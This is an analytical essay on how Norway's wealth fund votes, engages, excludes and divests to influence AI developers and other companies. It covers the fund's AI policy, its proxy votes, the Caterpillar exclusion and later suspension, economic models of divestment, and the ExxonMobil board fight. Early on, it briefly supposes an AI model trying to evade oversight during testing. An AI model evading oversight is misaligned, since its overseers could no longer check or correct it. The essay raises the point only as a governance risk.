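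The policy lists privacy, discrimination, misinformation and manipulation among the dangers of AI. It does not mention people losing control of an advanced AI system, or using one to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

Some of its general wording would still cover those dangers. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want "additional controls" on any system that could pose particularly severe risks, both during development and after release. They also expect companies to evaluate what would happen if a system failed. Fund staff could cite either passage to ask Alphabet what it would do if a model tried to evade oversight during testing.

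The policy therefore supports disclosure, board oversight and independent testing, but is vague on the fourth kind of request a fund can make, limits on development or release. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not say what the additional controls are, who decides that a system needs them, or whether they include stopping development or release. A company could adopt an AI policy, set up a board committee and commission a yearly audit, and still have nobody with the authority to halt a release.

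A year after publishing the policy, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies generally needed to do more, and that boards in particular had to build competence in AI (Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024)). Training may well help the directors of a retailer that has just started to use AI, but directors of an AI developer may already understand the danger and still approve a release because a rival is close behind.

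The fund has been more specific about children's rights online. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reviewed 195 corporate reports and found that only 27 percent of the companies disclosed anything meaningful on the subject. In 2025 the fund and UNICEF published guidance on what companies should report. Similar guidance on testing advanced models would let the fund compare Alphabet's answers with Microsoft's.

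### How the fund voted on AI

The fund's records for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, and for Microsoft in December 2025, include these votes.

| Company | Request | Fund's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on customer data and government use of cloud and AI | For | 6.0% |
| Alphabet | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% |
| Meta | Assessment of chatbots' effect on data protection | For | 6.6% |
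| Microsoft | Report on operating in countries with serious human rights concerns | For | Over 27% |
| Microsoft | Assessment of human rights due diligence | Against | Over 26% |
| Alphabet | Report on improper use of data in AI | Against | 12.3% |
| Meta | Report on improper use of data in AI | Against | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% |
| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate commitments | Against | 18.4% |
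| Alphabet | Report on climate goals and data-centre power | Against | 7.4% |
| Meta | Report on data centres and climate commitments | Against | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | Against | 1.5% |

The fund also opposed proposals at Microsoft on censorship by generative AI, oversight of AI data, and the use of AI in oil and gas production. GeekWire reports the two Microsoft results.

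The first proposal in the table attracted the most attention. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, wanted Alphabet to report on how gaps in its oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Their main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. The investors were also worried that Alphabet had dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance when it revised its AI principles in 2025. Alphabet's board replied that the company's privacy framework and existing disclosures were enough.

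Marcela Pinilla of Zevin wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. These questions also matter for more extreme risks, because a developer that cannot see what a customer does with a model may not notice that the customer is planning a cyberattack or that the model itself is behaving dangerously.

The coalition's members held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares directly, compared with the Norwegian fund's $50 billion. Nolan reports that the campaign gained momentum when the fund announced its support. Even so, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that the proposal won only about 18.5 percent of the votes outside the insiders' Class B shares. If the fund owned about 1.2 percent of the Class A shares, it cast around 70 million of the 744 million votes in favour. The proposal on AI data, which the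 fund opposed, won twice as many votes. Few large investors seem to have followed Norway's lead on either proposal.

The fund's published reasons give companies little to act on. For each proposal in the table that it supported, the fund used the same paragraph, a general statement that it may back reasonable requests when a company's disclosure falls short. It did not say what was missing from Alphabet's reporting on misinformation or government customers. For each proposal it opposed, it wrote that the company did not appear to have significant gaps in managing or reporting the risk. The fund's staff may explain more in private, but other shareholders cannot learn from those explanations.

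The vote on the audit committee's charter is defensible under the fund's policy, which makes the board accountable for AI without requiring a particular committee to oversee it. But Alphabet's new risk and compliance committee had barely begun work, so the fund could reasonably have asked for more evidence before concluding there was no significant gap.

The fund could also hold boards accountable by opposing directors. In 2026 its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, supported every director at Alphabet and Amazon and all but one at Meta. Its objections were unrelated to AI. It withheld its vote from John Elkann at Meta over concerns about the time he could devote to the job, and it opposed Satya Nadella at Microsoft because he is both chair and chief executive.

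The fund is clearer about executive pay than about model testing, so a board can work out what kind of pay package would win the fund's vote but not what kind of testing would. The fund wants a large part of a chief executive's yearly pay to be in shares that the executive cannot sell for five to ten years, and it opposed pay packages at Alphabet and Microsoft because they didn't meet this standard. In November 2026 it announced that it would again vote against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, according to The News International's *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again* (2026).

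### Fewer proposals backed and none filed

The fund's votes on AI match its wider voting record. In 2025 it voted with boards on 94 percent of 108,325 items and supported 73 sustainability proposals, down from 160 in 2024.

The fund backed 87 fewer sustainability proposals in 2025 than in 2024, partly because fewer reached ballots. Norges Bank Investment Management counted 316, down from 472. The fund's rate of support also fell, from 34 to 23 percent. At the 2024 rate, it would have backed about 107 of the 316, so the smaller number of proposals accounts for about 53 of the 87 and the lower rate for the other 34. In 2026 the fund supported two of nine AI proposals, a share almost the same as its overall rate in 2025.

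The manager says it supported a smaller share of proposals because it considered many of them misdirected or too unimportant to the company. It also cites a more polarised debate, in which some companies face shareholder proposals with conflicting demands. Future in Our Hands, a Norwegian environmental group, criticised the decline in support.

The totals do not show whether the proposals became worse or the fund became stricter. A better test would compare the fund's votes only on proposals resubmitted with the same wording, because any change in those votes would have to result from a change at the company or the fund.

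The fund also stopped filing its own proposals after two years. That matters more for AI safety than its votes do, because it can only vote on what somebody files, and no proposal on loss of control or independent testing has yet reached a ballot. The fund could file a proposal asking Alphabet to publish the results of outside tests before each major release. This would fit the fund's AI policy, and the fund could word it loosely enough to avoid its own objection to prescriptive proposals.

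### What the talks have changed

In 2025, the fund discussed governance or sustainability with 815 companies in 1,498 meetings. It counted 422 meetings on climate change, 369 on the management of workers, 84 on human rights and 16 on data privacy. It had no separate category for AI. Staff may have raised AI under another heading, such as "other governance topics", but the figures do not show how often they asked an AI developer about safety.

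The privacy meetings involved companies worth 3 percent of the equity portfolio. Alphabet and Microsoft together make up more than that, so the fund evidently did not discuss privacy, which its AI policy names as a risk, with every large developer in its portfolio. The manager's annual report mostly describes AI as a tool for the manager's own work. For example, the manager uses language models to check every company for signs of fraud or forced labour on the day it enters the portfolio.

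The manager has published no example of an AI developer that changed its practice after such talks. Its best evidence that talks work comes from its work on climate. Staff compared 59 companies that they had specifically asked to adopt net zero targets with two groups of companies they had not asked. One group matched the 59 on industry, size and emissions, and the other consisted of high emitters just below the level at which the fund starts talks. Of the 59, 17 percent set science-based targets, a higher rate than in either comparison group.

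This test is more careful than most investors attempt, but 17 percent of 59 is only ten companies. In a sample this small, chance could move the figure by about ten percentage points in either direction. The fund may also have raised targets with companies that already seemed likely to adopt them, and other investors were pressing many of the same companies. The manager claims only that its talks "can play a role".

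The fund could not repeat this test for AI. It owns shares in perhaps half a dozen listed companies that train the most advanced models, all large enough to be priorities for talks, which would leave no similar companies for comparison. It would have to rely on the details of each case. Suppose the fund asked Microsoft in March to let a named outside group test its next model, and Microsoft agreed in June while Alphabet and Amazon changed nothing. That would be reasonable evidence of influence, particularly if the fund had published its request beforehand. A new AI committee somewhere in the industry would be much weaker evidence, because regulators, employees, customers and other investors also want such committees.

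Executive pay is again a useful comparison. For three years the fund and other asset managers pressed for simpler share awards with long holding periods. In 2025 the proxy adviser ISS changed its American policy to favour such awards. The fund's manager had considered the old policy a key obstacle for companies that shared its view. Other investors wanted the same change, so the fund cannot take all the credit. But the request was narrow, public and repeated every year, and outsiders could easily see when ISS had met it.

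### Palantir: risk management or politics?

Palantir sells data-analysis software to customers including the CIA, the Pentagon, American immigration agencies and Israel's military. At Palantir's annual meeting on 3 June 2026, the fund voted for all three shareholder proposals. The proposals were for a review of the company's human rights checks, an assessment of its effect on human rights, and a report on its political contributions.

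The fund had no chance of outvoting Palantir's management. It held 1.22 percent of the company's shares and 0.89 percent of the votes at the end of 2025, and the founders control the board indefinitely, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). But a co-filer quoted in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) said 56 percent of investors other than insiders supported the impact assessment, as the fund did.

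A Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint treats the vote as a sign that the fund is becoming more political. Amnesty International and several Norwegian parties had condemned its investment in Palantir. The fund rarely opposes management, and supporting every shareholder proposal at a company was exceptional. Norway had suspended new ethical exclusions in November 2025, which left the fund fewer other ways to respond to public anger.

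The vote has a simple financial justification. Palantir depends on government contracts, and it could lose business or face lawsuits if customers used its software to violate human rights. Even an investor with no interest in Norwegian politics might want to know how the company checks for such misuse. Most outside votes favoured the impact assessment.

In its other votes at Palantir, the fund supported the executives' pay and every director, including the co-founders Alex Karp and Peter Thiel, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's voting record, *Vår stemmegivning*. These votes do not look much like a political protest, because a fund that mainly wanted to show its disapproval would probably have opposed the pay or at least one director.

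In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders voted on a request for an assessment of the company's human rights checks, after reports that Israel's military had used its products for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The request resembled the one at Palantir and was just as sensitive in Norway, but the fund sided with management. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reports that Microsoft had by then disabled some of the software involved after an investigation. That fits the fund's stated reason for its vote, that Microsoft had no significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk.

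But the fund supported the other human rights proposal at Microsoft, on operating in countries with poor records. The Reuters reporters Fouche and Adomaitis quote the fund giving the same general reason that it later gave at Palantir. The fund was evidently judging each request separately, and differences between the companies' safeguards explain its choices more easily than a wish to please critics at home does. Public pressure may still have affected how closely its staff examined Palantir, since some influence of that kind is hard to avoid for a fund that belongs to Norway's citizens.

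Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the human rights assessment on 8 December 2026. The filers of the new proposal hold more than $300 million of shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's filers held. If the fund now supports the proposal, its manager should explain what has changed at Microsoft since 2025, because the manager's standard paragraph would not show whether the fund was responding to new evidence or to new pressure.

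In October 2026 an expert committee advised the finance ministry to give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). If the ministry followed this advice, the fund would rely more on votes and talks in disputes over companies such as Palantir, and its critics in Oslo and Washington would have more reason to examine each vote or talk for political motives.

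## Norway's exclusions, their suspension in 2025, and whether selling works

Norway's fund can also sell all its shares in a company, and for two decades it had a formal procedure for doing so on ethical grounds. Parliament suspended that procedure in November 2025, largely so that the fund would not have to sell its biggest technology holdings. Economists disagree about how much a sale would have achieved.

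### How the fund excluded companies

Norway has had guidelines for excluding companies from its fund since 2004. Under the Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines*, the fund must earn lasting returns for present and future generations and avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations. Some products, including tobacco, cannabis, coal and certain weapons, rule a company out however it behaves. A company can also be unacceptable because of its conduct, such as human rights abuses, corruption or severe environmental damage.

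The Council on Ethics, an independent body appointed by the ministry, investigated companies and recommended excluding them or placing them under observation, a formal warning. The central bank's Executive Board then decided, after considering whether talks or some other measure might work better. The board usually, but not always, followed the Council's advice, according to the Reuters reporter Fouche. Once the fund had sold its shares, the bank published the company's name and the Council published its full reasoning. Other investors could then use the Council's research, which had sometimes taken years.

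None of the criteria mentions AI. A developer whose model helped attackers shut down hospitals might fall under the last conduct criterion, which covers other violations of fundamental ethical norms. The Council would not have needed to wait for the attack, because the guidelines cover the risk of present or future violations (Norges Bank, 2025). But the threshold is high, and it is much harder to show that an untested model poses an unacceptable risk than to show how a bulldozer has already been used.

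The fund holds shares in more than 7,000 companies and excludes well over a hundred. Norges Bank Investment Management calculates that, since 2006, exclusions have lowered the return on the fund's equity benchmark by 2.42 percentage points in total, or 0.03 points a year. At that rate, exclusions would cost about 5 billion kroner a year on the fund's present equities. Excluding companies for their products lowered the return by 3.51 points, mainly because weapons makers did well, while excluding companies for their conduct raised it by 1.10 points.

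These figures are a poor guide to the cost of excluding AI companies. The fund's six largest AI-related holdings are worth almost 90 times its former stake in Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker whose exclusion led to the suspension.

### Caterpillar and the technology companies

The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* is dated 2 July 2025. At the end of 2024, the fund owned 1.23 percent of the company, worth 24.4 billion kroner. The Council had no doubt that Caterpillar's products were being used for extensive violations of international humanitarian law. The company had done nothing to prevent this, and deliveries of the machinery to Israel were about to resume.

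The Board accepted the recommendation on 8 August and announced its decision on 25 August. Norges Bank's *Decisions on exclusion* names Caterpillar and five Israeli banking companies, and records the Board's view that talks or other measures would not be appropriate. In September the US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the Caterpillar decision, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*.

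Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the decision would become a "template". Cloud companies also sell general-purpose products that an army can misuse. Stoltenberg said in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) that the Council planned to look into Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet soon. The fund's holdings in these three companies were worth $103 billion at the end of June 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) gives a much higher figure for the technology shares at risk, evidently because it covers more companies.

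On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 (European Pensions, *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*) to suspend the Council's recommendations and the bank's decisions on them. The governing Labour Party had proposed the suspension that same day, without the usual committee stage (ICAN Norge, *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*).

Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, argues in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the fund was never about to lose its technology shares and that the decision "had no root in reality". The rules partly support her, since the Board could have rejected the Council's advice or chosen talks instead. Microsoft, unlike Caterpillar, had also already disabled some of the software involved. Still, Stoltenberg's fear had some basis, because the Board had just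 followed the Council's advice on a large American company. He could have reduced the risk by asking the Board to consider the size of a holding, without stopping every new exclusion.

Under the interim rules, the Council passes its findings to the bank but may not recommend exclusion. The bank may lift existing exclusions but not add new ones. It can still talk to companies, vote, and sell shares for financial reasons. It made 58 of these "risk-based" divestments in 2025. By its own calculation, the 633 it has made since 2012 have earned the fund an extra 12 billion kroner. Fouche reports that none of the cases the Council has sent to the bank since the suspension has led to a sale.

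### What the review proposed

The committee that reviewed the rules, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. It wants the bank, as a general rule, to try talks and votes first and to exclude a company only if they fail. The Council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them.

According to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026), the Council's advice would also stop being public. NHH reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them would still be published, presumably in the bank's own account. If so, outsiders would learn why the fund had excluded a company, but not about cases where the Council found a serious risk and the bank kept the shares. Those cases would matter most to someone trying to judge whether the fund spares its largest holdings.

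Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones. Larger holdings cost more to sell, so the fund could exclude a small software company for conduct it would tolerate at Alphabet.

Parliament has not yet decided, and the interim rules stay in force until it adopts new ones. The report goes out for consultation before the government makes a proposal, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Most of the public argument has been about another recommendation, to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons.

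### Leaving or staying to complain

Customers or members who dislike what an organisation does can leave or stay and complain. These options are usually called exit and voice, after the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway barely improved when lorries began to compete with it. Its most demanding customers switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the railway could survive without their money because the state covered its losses.

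The same thing can happen among shareholders. At Meta, about 33 percent of independent votes backed the 2026 proposal on AI data. If a third of those supporters had sold to investors who opposed it, that share would have fallen to about 22 percent.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) turned Hirschman's question into a model in *Exit versus Voice*. In the model, companies choose between a harmful technology and a cleaner one that costs more, and investors care at least a little about other people. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $1 billion and spares everyone else $3 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000, while other people would gain about $2 billion after subtracting the other shareholders' losses. She should vote for the measure even if she values a stranger's dollar at only a ten-thousandth of a cent. Norway's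 fund, with 1 percent of the company, would lose $10 million, so it would need to value a stranger's dollar at about half a cent to vote the same way.

Selling requires investors to care much more about others than voting does. The company adopts the measure only if its share price would otherwise fall by more than the measure costs. Less scrupulous investors buy most of the shares that others sell, which limits the fall, and each seller gives up diversification for a very small effect on the price. In the model, voting produces the best result for society if a majority of investors care even slightly about others, while selling does so only if all of them care significantly. If most investors are entirely selfish, the vote fails and selling achieves more.

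The result depends on shareholders being able to decide the matter by majority vote. The model also assumes that investors agree on the size of the harm and vote as though their own vote decided the outcome. At Meta, shareholders can't decide the matter by majority vote because Zuckerberg has most of the votes, and elsewhere a vote on a safety proposal is usually advisory. The model therefore gives a fund a good reason to vote its shares at Microsoft or Amazon, but a weaker one at a company whose founder can ignore the result. Selling doesn't necessarily work at Meta either, because the share price still has to fall far enough for Zuckerberg to care.

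### How much a sale raises the cost of capital

If enough investors refuse to own a company, its share price falls until the expected return attracts others. The company then has to offer new investors that higher return, and some projects stop being worthwhile. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated the size of this effect. In a simple version of their model, with two equally volatile groups of shares, the rise in the return investors require is roughly

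p × d × (1 − ρ²) × s/(1 − s)

Here p is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, d is the shunned companies' fraction of the market, s is the fraction of investors' wealth held by investors who refuse to own those companies, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns of the shunned companies and the rest of the market. If the two groups' returns move closely together, other investors can buy more of the shunned shares and less of everything else without taking much extra risk, so they require little extra return for doing so.

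Suppose AI companies make up 20 percent of the market, their returns have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of it, and shares earn an extra return of 5 percent. If public funds with 5 percent of all investors' wealth sold every AI company, the return investors require from those companies would rise by 5 × 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.053, or about 0.02 percentage points. Few boards would cancel a data centre because it had to earn 9.02 percent a year instead of 9 percent.

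Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate for socially conscious investors in the United States was even smaller, a change of less than 0.005 percentage points in the cost of capital. Those investors would have to own more than 80 percent of investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

The effect looks slightly larger when expressed in share prices. A company valued at 30 times the cash it pays out would lose about 0.6 percent of its value in the AI example. In theory, the company would accept outside testing that cost 0.2 percent of its value if the funds promised to buy the shares back in return, but it would not accept a delay that cost 2 percent. Managers might not notice the loss, because large technology shares often move by more than 0.6 percent in a day.

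Some evidence suggests that shunning a company has more effect than this. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares returned around 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, and attributed this to investors avoiding them. But these companies also faced lawsuits and were unusually profitable, so avoidance may explain only part of the gap. Tobacco is also a small industry that many institutions have avoided for decades, whereas AI companies are among the most popular shares in the world.

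Selling shares could also make a company behave worse if it raises the company's cost of capital. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, 2022) found that polluting companies polluted considerably more when their financing became more expensive, while clean companies improved little when theirs became cheaper. Companies short of money favour quick returns from what they already do, so an AI developer might release a model early or cut its testing staff.

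### Keeping the more careful companies

A fund that excludes the whole industry gives no developer a reason to improve, because it excludes the careful ones too. In *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier propose "tilting", in which the fund holds a company in a harmful industry only if the company has taken steps to reduce the harm. Tilting lets the company grow, but it also rewards managers who care about the share price for taking those steps.

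Suppose excluding a developer shrinks it by 1 percent and reduces the danger it poses in proportion, from 100 to 99. If the fund instead tilts, buying the shares on condition that outsiders test every model, the company stays the same size. But if testing makes each model 10 percent safer, the danger falls to 90, a reduction ten times as large as the one from exclusion. Exclusion reduces the danger more if testing makes hardly any difference, and somebody who believes that no known safeguard would control a very advanced system would have little reason to prefer one developer over another.

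To tilt its holdings, a fund needs a public standard that a company can meet and outsiders can check. Norway's AI policy is too vague to serve as one. The fund would have to say, for example, that it will own less of any developer that releases a major model without publishing an outside evaluation.

### Selling old shares and refusing new ones

When a fund sells its Microsoft shares, Microsoft loses no cash. The sale affects Microsoft only if it lowers the share price, because the company may then have to use more shares to pay employees or buy another company.

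A fund that refuses to buy newly issued shares withholds money from the company itself. The big listed developers rarely raise money this way, since they pay for most of their AI work from profits and buy back more shares than they issue. But they borrow heavily to build data centres, and public funds also buy bonds. A fund that objects to a developer's behaviour could refuse to buy its next bond issue, although other lenders would probably replace it at a slightly higher interest rate.

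Anthropic's flotation was a much larger opportunity. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. Norway's fund would have bought about $1 billion of them if it had wanted the same proportion of the sale as it owns of Nvidia. Suppose large public funds together would have bought 10 percent, or $8.1 billion, and all of them had refused.

If the funds had stayed out and nobody had replaced them, Anthropic would still have sold 882 million shares, more than the 825 million it had planned a few days earlier. To reduce the sale to the planned number, the funds would have had to decline to buy 16 percent of the shares. Even then, at $83 a share, Anthropic would have raised $68 billion, more than the $61 billion it had expected at the middle of its price range.

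More likely, others would have bought the shares at a lower price. If the price had fallen to $78, the top of the original range, Anthropic would have raised $4.9 billion less. That amount would have covered only about 25 days of the contractual payments due in the following year, and the company already had $131 billion. A refusal on this scale could have embarrassed Anthropic and cost it some money, but it could not have stopped the company from training its next model.

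Refusing to buy shares at the flotation also achieves little if the fund buys them a few months later because they have joined its index. Other investors can foresee that purchase and will pay more at the flotation if they expect to sell to index funds. Norges Bank Investment Management already screens flotations for sustainability and governance risks and examines companies before they enter its benchmark. In 2025 it looked closely at 423 new entrants and declined to invest in 17. To put real pressure on a developer, it would have to announce before the flotation what the company must do, and buy no shares until the company had done it.

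A public fund's refusal to invest matters more when few other investors are available, as in a developer's early funding rounds. It has little effect once a company is popular enough to raise $81 billion in one sale.

### Why the largest companies are hard to leave

A fund that excludes a company earns a different return from its index. Tracking error measures how much that difference varies from year to year. If the fund reinvests the money in the rest of its portfolio, the tracking error is the weight of the shares it sold multiplied by their volatility relative to the rest of the portfolio.

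The six AI-related holdings make up about 10 percent of Norway's whole fund, including its bonds. If their return relative to the fund's other shares has a volatility of 15 percentage points a year, excluding them would produce a tracking error of about 1.5 points. The finance ministry limits the tracking error from all of the manager's decisions combined to 1.25 points. Excluding Caterpillar, at about 0.1 percent of the fund, would have added a few hundredths of a point at most.

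If the six companies then beat the rest of the market by 10 percentage points in a single year, the fund would miss out on about 217 billion kroner. That is 1.3 percent of its equities, more than half of what all its ethical exclusions have cost since 2006. It would gain as much if the six companies trailed the market by the same margin. A fund worried about an AI crash might therefore have a financial reason to own fewer AI shares, but its manager would be judged every year against an index that includes them.

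Ethical exclusions do not count against this limit, because companies excluded on the Council's advice are also removed from the benchmark, as Norges Bank (2025) told the ministry. The manager's measured tracking error therefore stays the same. Norwegians still bear the risk of owning a portfolio that differs from the world market, which explains why Stoltenberg, who answers for the fund's contribution to the budget, was more worried than a portfolio manager needed to be. Under the interim rules, the fund can sell companies only for financial reasons, and those sales do count against the limit.

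### The threat to sell

Selling and voting need not be alternatives. Hirschman thought complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave, provided leaving is not so easy that people leave without complaining. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (2009) how this can work for a large shareholder. If managers care about the share price, and other investors take a sale as a sign that the seller knows something bad about the company, the prospect of a sale can change what managers do before the shareholder sells.

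The threat of a sale can change a company's behavior only if the company believes the fund would sell, knows what would prevent the sale, and expects the fund to keep its shares or buy back in if it complies. Norway's fund can meet the last condition, since it has reversed 39 of its financial divestments since 2012. But after Stoltenberg's explanation of the suspension, large technology companies have little reason to fear an ethical exclusion. The *Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu, quoted by Tollersrud, warns that weakening the Council also encourages political interests at home and abroad to press Norway harder.

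American retaliation makes the threat to sell even less believable. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, and the State Department objected when the fund sold its shares in a company that made up a tiny fraction of them.

The fund could more easily carry out a threat to sell only part of its Microsoft stake. A quarter of the stake is worth about 87 billion kroner, or 0.4 percent of the fund. If Microsoft's return relative to the replacement shares has a volatility of 20 percentage points a year, selling that quarter would add only about 0.08 points of tracking error. The fund could tell Microsoft privately that it would sell on financial grounds if the company kept refusing outside tests of its models. It would still have three-quarters of its votes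 after the sale. The sale would barely move the share price, but Microsoft's board would find it hard to ignore a public explanation from the world's largest shareholder.

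## Two campaigns that changed boards: proxy access and ExxonMobil

A fund that keeps its shares can also try to change the board. In 2014 New York City's pension funds began pressing companies to let long-term shareholders nominate directors, and within five years more than 600 companies had agreed. In 2021 several large public funds helped a tiny investment firm win three seats on ExxonMobil's board. Both campaigns got most of what they asked for, which few shareholder campaigns do. It is less clear how much they changed the companies' behavior.

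### Putting a candidate on the company's ballot

A board normally chooses the only candidates on its company's ballot. A shareholder who wants to run someone else has to prepare separate voting papers, send them to the other shareholders and pay for the campaign. Proxy access avoids that expense by putting the shareholder's candidate in the company's own papers. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule giving this right to shareholders who together had held 3 percent of a company for three years. A federal appeals court struck it down a year later because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects (Gregory, Grapsas and Holland, *Proxy Access*, 2020). Shareholders could still propose the same terms at individual companies.

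Scott Stringer, then New York City's comptroller, filed proxy access proposals at 75 companies at once. Davis Polk's *New York City Pension Funds Announce Filing of 75 Proxy Access Shareholder* lists 33 coal, oil, gas and utility companies, 24 companies whose boards lacked diversity, and 25 where many shareholders had opposed executive pay. Some companies belonged to more than one group. Every proposal asked the company to let shareholders who had held 3 percent of its stock for three years nominate up to a quarter of the board, which investors could support even if they disagreed about climate change or diversity.

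Some companies resisted proxy access. Whole Foods planned a version open only to a single investor with 9 percent of the shares, and SEC staff let it leave out a shareholder's conflicting proposal. Within six weeks, more than two dozen companies tried to do the same. The SEC's chair then suspended such rulings, and BlackRock warned that it might vote against directors who did not offer a meaningful form of proxy access. In the end, none of the 75 companies excluded the city's proposal. An SEC ruling matters less when large investors are prepared to vote against directors. Amazon, by contrast, excluded proposals in 2026, and its directors kept their seats.

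Seven of the 75 companies settled and two dropped out because of mergers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *2015 Shareowner Initiatives Postseason Report* (2015). The other 66 proposals went to a vote and averaged 56 percent support. Forty-three won a majority, and the one at ExxonMobil fell just short with 49.4 percent. CalPERS helped canvass other shareholders, and Norway's wealth fund announced it would support proposals on these terms.

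The number of American companies offering proxy access on similar terms rose from six in 2014 to more than 600 by September 2019, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer’s Boardroom Accountability Campaign Delivers 10,000% Growth in Proxy Access* (2019). The comptroller's office attributed nearly a third of the adoptions to the city's own proposals. Many of the other companies were responding to other investors or could predict the outcome of a vote.

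### A right that shareholders rarely use

By the end of 2019, only one shareholder had used proxy access to get a candidate onto an American company's ballot. A trust that owned 3.8 percent of The Joint Corp., a chain of chiropractic clinics, nominated a hedge fund founder, and the board supported him. An earlier attempt, at National Fuel Gas, failed because the company's bylaw barred investors who meant to influence control of the company. Most such bylaws have a similar condition. Kahan and Rock (2011), in *The Insignificance of Proxy Access*, had predicted few nominations and little impact.

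Few investors can reach 3 percent at the largest companies. A 3 percent stake in Microsoft was worth about $83 billion in mid-2026. Most companies let up to 20 shareholders combine their holdings, but Norway's fund avoids joining such groups.

The right might still influence a board that fears someone will use it. Stringer's office said that proxy access had pushed 62 companies to nominate 77 directors who were women or people of colour. But its 2015 report said that the companies that made the first of these appointments had probably begun their searches before the proposals arrived.

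*Governance Changes through Shareholder Initiatives* (Bhandari, Iliev and Kalodimos, 2016) measured how the 75 companies' shares reacted when the city announced its campaign. The announcement was a surprise, so earlier prices would not have reflected it. The shares gained 0.53 percent more than market movements would explain, or $10.3 billion in total. The R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, examined 65 votes held by June 2015 and found that shareholders lost $14.6 billion at companies where proxy access passed. Although the announcement shows only what investors expected, it is a better test than the votes. Investors can often guess the result of a vote beforehand, and more than half of the companies where the city's proposals passed had been chosen for their links to fossil fuels, in a year when oil prices moved sharply.

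Managers resisted proxy access most at the companies that stood to gain most from it. In the published version, Bhandari, Iliev and Kalodimos (2020) conclude that adoptions were concentrated at large companies that were already well governed. A campaign for outside testing of AI models could follow the same pattern, with developers that already allow outside testers agreeing fastest.

### How ExxonMobil lost three seats

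ExxonMobil later adopted proxy access, but Engine No. 1 could not have used it because the firm had opened only in December 2020 and owned 0.02 percent of the company. It instead ran a conventional proxy contest, with four candidates for a board of twelve. Reuters reported that the contest cost $12.5 million. CalSTRS owned over $300 million of ExxonMobil shares and backed all four candidates from the day the campaign began.

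The campaign's case was mainly financial. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) describes a decade in which the company's market value halved and its net debt rose from $8 billion to $63 billion. Engine No. 1 calculated that ExxonMobil was investing in oil and gas projects that broke even at $87 a barrel, compared with $47 to $60 for its rivals' projects. If climate policy reduced demand for oil, ExxonMobil's reserves would be among the first to become worthless. None of ExxonMobil's independent directors had worked in the oil and gas industry.

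ExxonMobil answered that it was investing in carbon capture and that it wanted directors who had run very large companies. It also appointed three new directors in early 2021, which satisfied one hedge fund but not Engine No. 1. One of the three, Wan Zulkiflee, lost his seat at the May meeting (ExxonMobil, 2021).

| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes (millions) | Large supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
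| Kaisa Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, public funds | Won |
| Gregory Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | BlackRock, Vanguard, public funds | Won |
| Alexander Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | BlackRock, State Street, public funds | Won |
| Douglas Oberhelman | ExxonMobil | 1,145 | | Lost |
| Anders Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | Public funds | Lost |

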